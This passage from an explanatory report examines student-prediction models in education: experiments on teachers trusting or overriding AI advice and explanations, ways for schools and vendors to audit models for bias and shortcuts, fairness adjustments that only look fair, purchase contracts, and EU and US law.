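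Galici says that teachers were more accurate than the model overall, but this result depends on how the researchers chose the students. They deliberately included four groups that the model got wrong and two that it got right, so its accuracy in the experiment was 33%. On ordinary students from the course, its balanced accuracy averaged 73%. A college that replaced the model with lecturers reading charts might well get less accurate predictions.

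The experiment may also underestimate teachers, because the lecturers had never met these students. When the researchers asked the lecturers what else they wanted to know, 56 comments mentioned performance in class, 54 mentioned background such as earlier grades, and 34 mentioned personal circumstances. A teacher with a class of 25 already knows much of this, though a lecturer with 300 students may not. One lecturer asked for the student's gender, which could have led that lecturer to rely on a spurious correlation.

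### Educators choosing between explanations

Explanations are supposed to help teachers judge whether a prediction has a sensible basis. For *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 university educators in technical subjects, the first five as a pilot. The other 21 each considered two related courses. They first ranked the behaviours they expected to separate passing students from failing ones, then saw three explanations of a model's predictions, without the names of the methods, and chose the one they trusted most. One explanation came from LIME and another from SHAP. The researchers had deliberately made the third wrong by presenting signs of passing as signs of failing.

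| Course | Chose SHAP | Chose LIME | Chose the wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, with classroom sessions | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online only | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The educators chose the wrong explanation 12 times out of 42 (29%), compared with about 14 times if they had picked at random. Only three of the 21 preferred the same method for both of their courses.

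Swamy and colleagues think that educators trusted whichever explanation fitted what they already believed. This is plausible, but the evidence is modest. The behaviours educators had ranked highest agreed with their chosen explanation in only about 26% of cases, and that figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for the explanations they rejected. The task was also harder than a teacher's usual one. The charts showed averages over many students in a course the educators had not taught, so they could not compare an explanation with a student they knew.

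Even so, 18 of the 21 could suggest improvements to a course based on the explanations, such as shorter videos or a more even spread of problems. These may be good ideas, but people can draw practical lessons from an explanation whether or not it is correct.

Many other studies measure only what people think of explanations. *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance of AI* (2025) concludes that explanations build trust and make it easier for teachers to accept a system's recommendations, which helps only when the recommendations are good. *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025) asked 12 participants to rate their trust and satisfaction after seeing a dashboard with no explanations, with explanations by teachers, and with explanations by a language model. In *Explainable Fuzzy Learner Modelling and Learning Analytics for Human-Centered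 Teacher Decision Support*, all four educators rated the system positively. These ratings don't show whether an educator would notice a faulty prediction.

In a much larger experiment, Lünich and Keller (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, showed each of 1,047 German students a decision tree that predicted dropout and measured how fair the students thought it was. Students thought simpler trees were slightly fairer because they felt they understood them better. Their fairness ratings did not depend on whether the label under the tree gave its accuracy as 95% or 65%.

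### Following and overriding wrong advice

The most direct tests give people advice that the researchers know to be wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other adults to decide whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". An AI model, GPT-4, supplied advice that was right 80% of the time. Everyone worked through 20 examples under each of five conditions:

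| What participants saw | Tutors wrong when the AI was wrong | Others wrong when the AI was wrong | Tutors' overall accuracy | Others' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 52% | 54% | 70% | 71% |
| AI's answer | 66% | 76% | 70% | 74% |
| Answer and written reasons | 75% | 80% | 73% | 75% |
| Answer and highlighted words | 65% | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Answer, reasons and highlighting | 72% | 84% | 73% | 77% |

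The examples the AI got wrong were hard, since people without advice also got about half of them wrong. Wrong advice made people do worse, and adding written reasons made them do worse still. The reasons also made people accept more of the correct advice, so they had no significant effect on overall accuracy. Tutors took longer with written reasons, spending about 10 seconds on each example compared with 6 when they saw only the answer.

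Tutors resisted wrong advice better than the other participants but also rejected more of the correct advice. Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 80%, more than either group averaged in any condition. The tutors were aged 18 to 29, so the results may not apply to teachers with decades of experience.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in general, shows how an explanation can seem to improve decisions without helping people spot errors. With a richer interface, people followed correct advice 77% of the time instead of 68%, but they overrode wrong advice only 35% of the time instead of 44%. Because the AI was right in 75% of cases, this greater willingness to follow its advice raised their share of good decisions from 62% to 67%. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved in the same way, the share would have stayed at 56%.

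In the largest experiment with practising teachers, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers each saw an exercise with a score of 5 out of 10. They also saw which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair score, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the score came from a colleague or from an algorithm, then asked them for their own grade.

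When the score was too harsh, the average gap between the teachers' own grades and the fair grade was 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had given the score and 1.59 points if they thought an algorithm had. The score itself was 3 points from the fair grade, so about half of the error remained in both cases. Goulas and colleagues report that the algorithm label made the gap 22% larger, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The simple difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or 14%. When the score was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

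On average, the teachers corrected the algorithm's harsh scores less than the colleague's, even though they rated the algorithm less favourably. According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Schools often put such teachers in charge of new software.

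If teachers treat risk scores the same way, they may be slow to challenge a prediction that is too pessimistic about a student. But the comparison is loose, because a risk score never comes with a list of right and wrong answers that a teacher could use to work out the correct value. Teachers might therefore find errors harder to catch, or they might be more cautious about the score.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered a trial of whether explanations help teachers tell good grading advice from bad. They planned to recruit 1,500 teachers and give them a suggested grade, the same grade with a short reason, or no suggestion. The registry entry lists no results. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a related trial of whether AI support reduces the effect of a student's name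 on the grade.

All of these experiments gave people wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people in aviation and monitoring tasks also overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. A student missing from a list of names is such a problem. None of the experiments gave teachers a list and measured how often they looked for students who had been wrongly left off.

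### Can teachers see the bias?

Teachers can sometimes see a model's bias. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a study of AI in school classrooms, students said that their teachers understand them as a whole, beyond what a system detects. Teachers were also wary of the systems and worried about tasks that did not match what a student knew. A teacher who has watched a student solve equations on the board can tell that a low mastery bar is wrong, and an adviser may know that a student stopped logging in because her laptop broke.

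A pattern of errors is much harder to notice. In the invented college from earlier, with 800 full-time and 200 part-time students, the model misses 40 of the 200 full-time dropouts and 30 of the 50 part-time ones. Suppose 20 advisers each look after 50 typical students. On average, an adviser will have two full-time students and one or two part-time students who drop out without a warning from the model. If anything, the adviser will think the model has more trouble with full-time students, although it is three times as likely to miss a part-time dropout. The bias shows up only when someone combines the advisers' records and counts the dropouts the model flagged as well as those it missed. In Wisconsin, the state measured the gap in false alarms between Black and White students by analyzing its own records.

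Teachers are also unlikely to question an error that matches their own expectations. For example, one grade model had probably learned from instructors' biased marks, and those instructors would have little reason to doubt its low predictions.

Bias can be easier to recognise in text than in a score. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four workshops with 22 public school educators on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu to design tools for auditing generative AI. One example of the problem was a ChatGPT answer that described Captain James Cook's death in Hawaiʻi as a tragic end to the visit, but left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought. A teacher who knows the history can see what is missing, but has nothing comparable to check in a risk score of 0.7.

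The educators wanted tools that would identify the sources behind an answer, show whether it reflected Western accounts or Native Hawaiian experience, and flag problematic content. A list of web links would not have been enough, because they wanted to trace a source's genealogy, meaning where its knowledge came from and through whom it had passed. Tracing genealogy is an important practice in Hawaiian culture. For a dropout model, similar questions might be which students' records it was trained on and who decided what counted as dropping out.

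Zhao and colleagues argue that a community should do the auditing, because teachers have little time and each knows only part of what matters. They recommend deciding who should take part, building the community's values into the tools, and reconsidering what audits are for. The workshops produced designs, so it is still unknown whether such tools would help teachers find more errors. Pooling what teachers notice would at least address the problem of the 20 advisers, if teachers also recorded the dropouts the model correctly flagged.

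## How a school or vendor could audit a model

Teachers often lack the time, tools or training to check AI systems themselves, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Most of an audit therefore falls to a school's data office, the vendor or an outside specialist. What each of them can find depends on how much of the system they can reach:

| Access | Tests | Who could run them |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and outcomes | Error rates by group, course and year | Any school that keeps its scores |
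| Training data | Duplicates, leakage, a baseline that ignores the student, missing group labels | The vendor, or a college for the records it supplied |
| Ability to query the model | Changing one input and holding the rest | The vendor, or a school with a test account |
| The model itself | Removing a component, retraining without an input, inspecting the inner layers | The vendor, or an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement |

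### With only scores and outcomes

The school first has to save every student's score on the day staff see it, including those of students the model did not flag. It also needs a record of who received help. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a flagged student who stayed was a false alarm or stayed because an adviser phoned.

At the end of the year, the school should count the dropouts the model missed and the continuing students it wrongly flagged, separately for each group, course and year. It should also compare predicted risks with actual results. If 100 students each had a predicted risk of 40%, about 40 of them should have dropped out. With this comparison, a large Wisconsin district could have discovered that the state's scores were too pessimistic.

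These counts can reveal a shortcut that stops working, such as the laptop rule in the invented course, but only after a year of bad predictions. They would not show that a model relies on something like family income, and they cannot show why there is a gap between groups.

### How many students an audit needs

Small numbers are the main obstacle for a single school. Suppose a college has 60 students with a disability, 15 of them drop out, and the model misses 6 of the 15. The miss rate m is 6/15, or 40%. A standard formula for the 95% interval is

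[m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 and n is 15, not 60, because the model can only miss students who drop out. The interval runs from about 20% to 64%. If the model misses 25% of dropouts in the rest of the college, the result for disabled students could be chance, or their true miss rate could be more than twice as high.

To estimate a miss rate of 40% to within about 10 percentage points, the college would need roughly 90 dropouts, or six years of data. By then the vendor will probably have changed the model. A vendor that sells one model to 50 similar colleges would have data on about 750 such dropouts after one year, so it could find a general problem that no college could detect alone. It would still have too little data to judge the model at any one college.

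### With the training data

Checking for duplicates takes minutes. The auditor sorts the rows by student, question and time and counts the repeats, which made up nearly a quarter of the ASSISTments file. To check for leakage, the auditor asks when each input became known. McConvey and colleagues wanted to score students on entry to college, so they removed later academic results. A column such as "date of last library return" might predict dropout very well, because students return their books when they leave.

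The next test is to compare the model with a baseline that ignores the student. For a tutoring system, the baseline is the rule described earlier, which predicts the more common answer. For an early warning system, it could use last year's dropout rate for each student's programme as the prediction. The full model should be clearly more accurate than the baseline.

The auditor also needs to know how many students have a recorded group. At the Ontario college that McConvey and her co-authors studied, only 47% of students had reported whether they were the first in their family to attend college. The researchers used this as an input to their model but could not compare errors by it. The "unknown gender" category held 154 of 168,550 students, including non-binary students, students who preferred not to answer and students with missing data. The auditor also needs to check how the outcome is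 defined, because the college counted withdrawal, academic failure and transfer to another institution all as a lack of success.

A model may not have learned the faults in its data, and error-free data can still contain proxies. A college can run many of these checks without the vendor's help because it usually keeps the records it feeds into the system, but it cannot check data that other institutions supplied.

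### With the ability to query the model

An auditor who can submit records and read the scores can test a suspect input directly. For a student with suspect input z and other inputs x, the effect of changing z to z′ is

f(x, z′) − f(x, z)

where f is the model's prediction. The auditor takes a few hundred real records, changes only the postal code, and counts how many students move across the cut-off.

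An audit that changes only one input can miss a shortcut that relies on several. Suppose a model flags students above 30% and gives one student a risk of 45%. Her postal code and the name of her old school, which is in the same poor neighbourhood, each add 10 points. Changing only the postal code lowers her risk to 35%, so the model still flags her. Changing the school as well lowers it to 25%, which removes the flag. Auditors should therefore change linked inputs together, which also avoids unrealistic records, such as a student who lives hundreds of miles from her school.

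The auditor still has to judge whether a change in the score is justified. A score should change when a student's absences change, but the test cannot show whether it should change with the student's age. The auditor also cannot test an input that nobody suspected.

### With the model itself

A vendor can retrain the model without the suspect input and compare the two versions. If the retrained model is as accurate, there is little reason to keep the input. But other inputs may carry similar information, so the vendor should also check whether the model still flags the same students. A vendor can test a component of the model in a similar way, by removing it. Dang and colleagues did this to trace the larger gap between richer and poorer students in AKT to its difficulty values.

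They also tested their audit by creating artificial data with a known bias against one group and confirming that the audit found it. A vendor could do the same by simulating a harsh marker in one course section. This need not be expensive, since Dang and his co-authors did all 72 training runs on one consumer graphics card.

Inspecting the inner layers may find shortcuts that nobody thought to look for. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, start from a network's mistakes on data it has not seen. If it calls some land birds "waterbirds", they look for what these pictures share, inside the network, with the waterbirds it recognised correctly. A lake in the background would be one answer. In mathematical terms, they take the list of numbers v that the network computes for a picture and keep only the part that lies along a few learned directions, the columns of a matrix A:

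s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

They choose A so that the network's last layer still outputs "waterbird" when given s instead of v. They then retrain the last layer to classify the full v correctly and s incorrectly, so that it stops relying on the shared part.

The method does not need anyone to label the backgrounds, but it would need care with student data. A bird's appearance determines whether it is a land bird or a waterbird, whereas a student who attends every class can still fail. Students predicted to pass will share good attendance whether they pass or fail, and the method might treat attendance as a shortcut. The method also produces a set of numbers rather than a name such as "owns a laptop", so someone has to work out what the numbers represent.

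### Five rules for knowledge tracing

Dang and colleagues give five rules for anyone who deploys knowledge tracing:

1. Audit each dataset and each student characteristic separately.
2. Report ABROCA with a permutation test and a margin of error, which comes from redrawing the students at random many times. Check individual skills as well as the average.
3. Repeat the audit after every change to the model's design.
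4. Do not count on reweighting or adversarial training to fix a failed audit. More realistic options are to go back to the earlier model, have people review mastery decisions for the affected skills and groups, or adjust the cut-offs.
5. Keep track of how many students have group labels from the time of data collection.

The rules are sound, but they mainly concern gaps between groups, so a model whose shortcut harms every group equally could pass. Extending the third rule to retraining on new data would also be wise, because retraining can change what a model relies on even if its design stays the same.

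Dang and colleagues did not test adjusted cut-offs. Adjusting the scores or the cut-offs may be the only option on the list for a college that buys its system, because this does not require access to the model's internals.

### Adjusting scores without opening the model

McConvey and colleagues tested six such adjustments. They could not experiment on the Ontario college's own system, which ran on a purchased platform, so they trained a gradient boosting model of the same general type on the college's records. They then treated this replica as a black box.

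The researchers could not check whether the replica gave the same predictions as the vendor's model, and they had no figures on how many students the vendor's model flagged. The error rates below therefore describe only the replica, though many colleges face the problem of adjusting scores from outside.

The source data had 875,697 records, one per student per semester, from 2008 to 2023. The researchers kept the 168,550 records from students' first semesters, of which 97,599 were for domestic students and 70,951 for international students. The replica used 46 inputs available at entry, including earlier grades, first language, part of the postal code, age and gender. It predicted whether a student would complete the programme in the time allowed, and its AUC on 42,138 held-out students was 0.86.

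The six methods work as follows:

- GetFair moves the single cut-off that applies to everyone.
- Decoupled classifiers recalculate the probabilities with a separate formula for each group.
- Reject option changes predictions close to the cut-off, to "will succeed" for a group it labels disadvantaged and to "at risk" for everyone else.
- Modification with bias scores (MBS) reverses selected predictions until the groups' error rates are within a set distance of each other.
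- Bias mitigation estimates how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces predictions that look biased.
- Group-balanced conformal prediction (GBCP) gives each group its own cut-off, chosen here to flag about half of every group.

The original bias mitigation method makes its estimates by querying the model. A college cannot query a sealed system, so the researchers trained a simpler model as a substitute.

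These are the results when the methods tried to even out the treatment of domestic and international students:

| Method | Predictions changed | Domestic students flagged | International students flagged | Domestic non-completers missed | International non-completers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% |
| GetFair | 942 | 21% | 8% | 50% | 56% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 0 | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% |
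| Reject option | 1,141 | 29% | 8% | 38% | 58% |
| MBS | 76 | 24% | 9% | 44% | 55% |
| Bias mitigation | 706 | 24% | 4% | 44% | 77% |
| GBCP | 15,485 | 53% | 56% | 16% | 9% |

GBCP missed far fewer students, but only because it flagged more than half of all students. McConvey and her co-authors calculate that a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers would have about 100 flagged students per adviser in the first weeks of term. The other methods either made little difference or moved errors from one group to another.

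### Two corrections that went the wrong way

Reject option and bias mitigation both widened the gap they were meant to close. The researchers had programmed both methods to treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, so both methods changed more of their predictions to "will succeed", although the replica already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students.

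McConvey and colleagues describe this as favouring a group that was already advantaged. The predictions do favour that group, but when a system offers help to the students it flags, an optimistic prediction can leave a student without that help. The published error rates imply that about four in five of the 706 international students whom bias mitigation removed from the list did not complete their programmes.

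For age and gender, the smallest group also had the lowest rate of predicted success, so the faulty assumption did no visible harm there. A college that tested the methods only on gender would not have discovered the fault.

The researchers then redefined the disadvantaged group as the one with the lowest rate of predicted success. With this change, reject option cut the gap in predicted success from 16.1 to 8.6 points, but the share of domestic non-completers it missed rose from 44% to 50%. Bias mitigation changed no predictions, because the researchers' version could only correct predictions for a minority. Neither definition shows which students are actually at a disadvantage. That depends on facts the scores do not include, such as why international students complete more often and what support they receive.

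### Fairness theatre

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that make the measures on a dashboard look fair while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. They do not mean deliberate deception. The term also excludes methods that change nothing, because those do not improve the dashboard measures.

Their clearest example is MBS applied to gender. Before the adjustment, among students who completed, the replica correctly predicted success for 97% of women, 93% of men and 67% of those of unknown gender. Afterwards, all three figures were above 99%. A dashboard that tracked this measure would have shown almost no gap.

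MBS achieved this by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of non-completers it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. An adviser would have seen a much shorter list of at-risk students, with no sign that anything was wrong.

Much of the original gap also depended on very few students, so the data could barely measure the gap that MBS changed 4,842 predictions to close. The test set had 42 students of unknown gender, and the published rates imply that only 18 of them completed. The model predicted 12 of those 18 correctly, and the 95% interval for that 67% rate runs from about 44% to 84%.

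When MBS had to bring domestic and international students within five points of each other, the only solution it found was to flag every student, so the researchers relaxed the limit to ten points. A college would therefore need to examine the errors behind any fairness measure it adopts, starting with how many struggling students the model no longer flags.

The study covers one college and students who entered before Canada capped international student visas in 2024, so the exact percentages will not carry over. It also has no records of which students received help. But the researchers balanced the replica's training data between students who completed and students who did not, an advantage that a vendor's model may lack.

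### What a purchase contract would have to grant

A college that cannot repair a model from outside needs rights to information and changes before it signs. Each level of the audit requires different terms:

- For tests on scores and outcomes: a dated export of every student's score, with the version of the model that produced it.
- For tests on the training data: the list of inputs, the definition of the outcome, the make-up of the training data by group, and the results of the vendor's own checks across all its customers.
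- For queries: a test account that accepts altered records and returns scores without affecting real students.
- For tests on the model itself: access for an independent auditor, and a duty on the vendor to retrain without an input if the college asks.

The college would also need notice before each update, so it can repeat the audit before staff see the new scores. McConvey and colleagues recommend regular audits shared with student representatives, remedies when gaps exceed an agreed limit, and a right to have the model retrained when the college's circumstances change.

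Vendors may object that such access exposes trade secrets. Using an outside auditor bound by confidentiality would address much of that concern, and a dated export of scores reveals very little. Bargaining power is a harder problem, because a few companies dominate the market and many colleges lack staff who can write or enforce technical terms. McConvey and her co-authors cite research in which formal audit rights achieved little for these reasons. If Ontario's 24 public colleges bought jointly, they would have more leverage and larger samples.

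A good contract also doesn't help with software that never goes through a formal purchase. Public bodies sometimes acquire AI through small purchases, subscriptions, donations or new features in products they already own, which might not trigger a review.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats some educational AI systems as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes these as systems that may determine someone's access to education or the course of their working life, such as software that scores exams. Schools may still use them, but the Act sets requirements for accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

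An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for education to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. One reason was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

Whether a student prediction model counts as high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that tutoring systems, adaptive exercises and learning analytics platforms that give teachers insights should generally not be classified as high-risk, unless their output contributes to a final grade or determines a student's level of study. A mastery bar that picks the next exercise, or a risk score that only prompts an adviser to call, would therefore probably not be high-risk.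 Using the mastery bar to decide who enters an advanced class would make it high-risk, and using the risk score to assign students to a programme probably would too.

Having a teacher confirm the decision does not change the classification. Article 6 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile individuals. Predicting a student's performance from personal records is very likely profiling. Schools also need to watch how they use a product, because under Article 25 of the Act as published in 2024, an organisation that puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

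Article 10 of that text requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This would cover part of the second level of the audit. However, many tutoring systems and adviser dashboards would not count as high-risk, so their providers would have no such duty even after December 2027.

The guidelines are not binding, and the boundary could still change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance company, reports that consultation on the draft closed on 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

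The United States has no comparable federal law for student prediction models, but older laws apply to the schools that use them. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids schools and colleges that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. Since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination, so a model that uses race as an input is easier to challenge than one that relies on a postal code. Colorado passed a law in 2024 covering AI in important decisions about education, but postponed it before it took effect, so schools there need to check which version applies.

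The federal student privacy law, FERPA, gives parents a right to inspect a school's records about their child, and the right passes to students when they turn 18 or enter college. A stored risk score probably counts as such a record, but the model's weights do not. Neither FERPA nor Title VI specifically requires a school or vendor to test a model for shortcuts.
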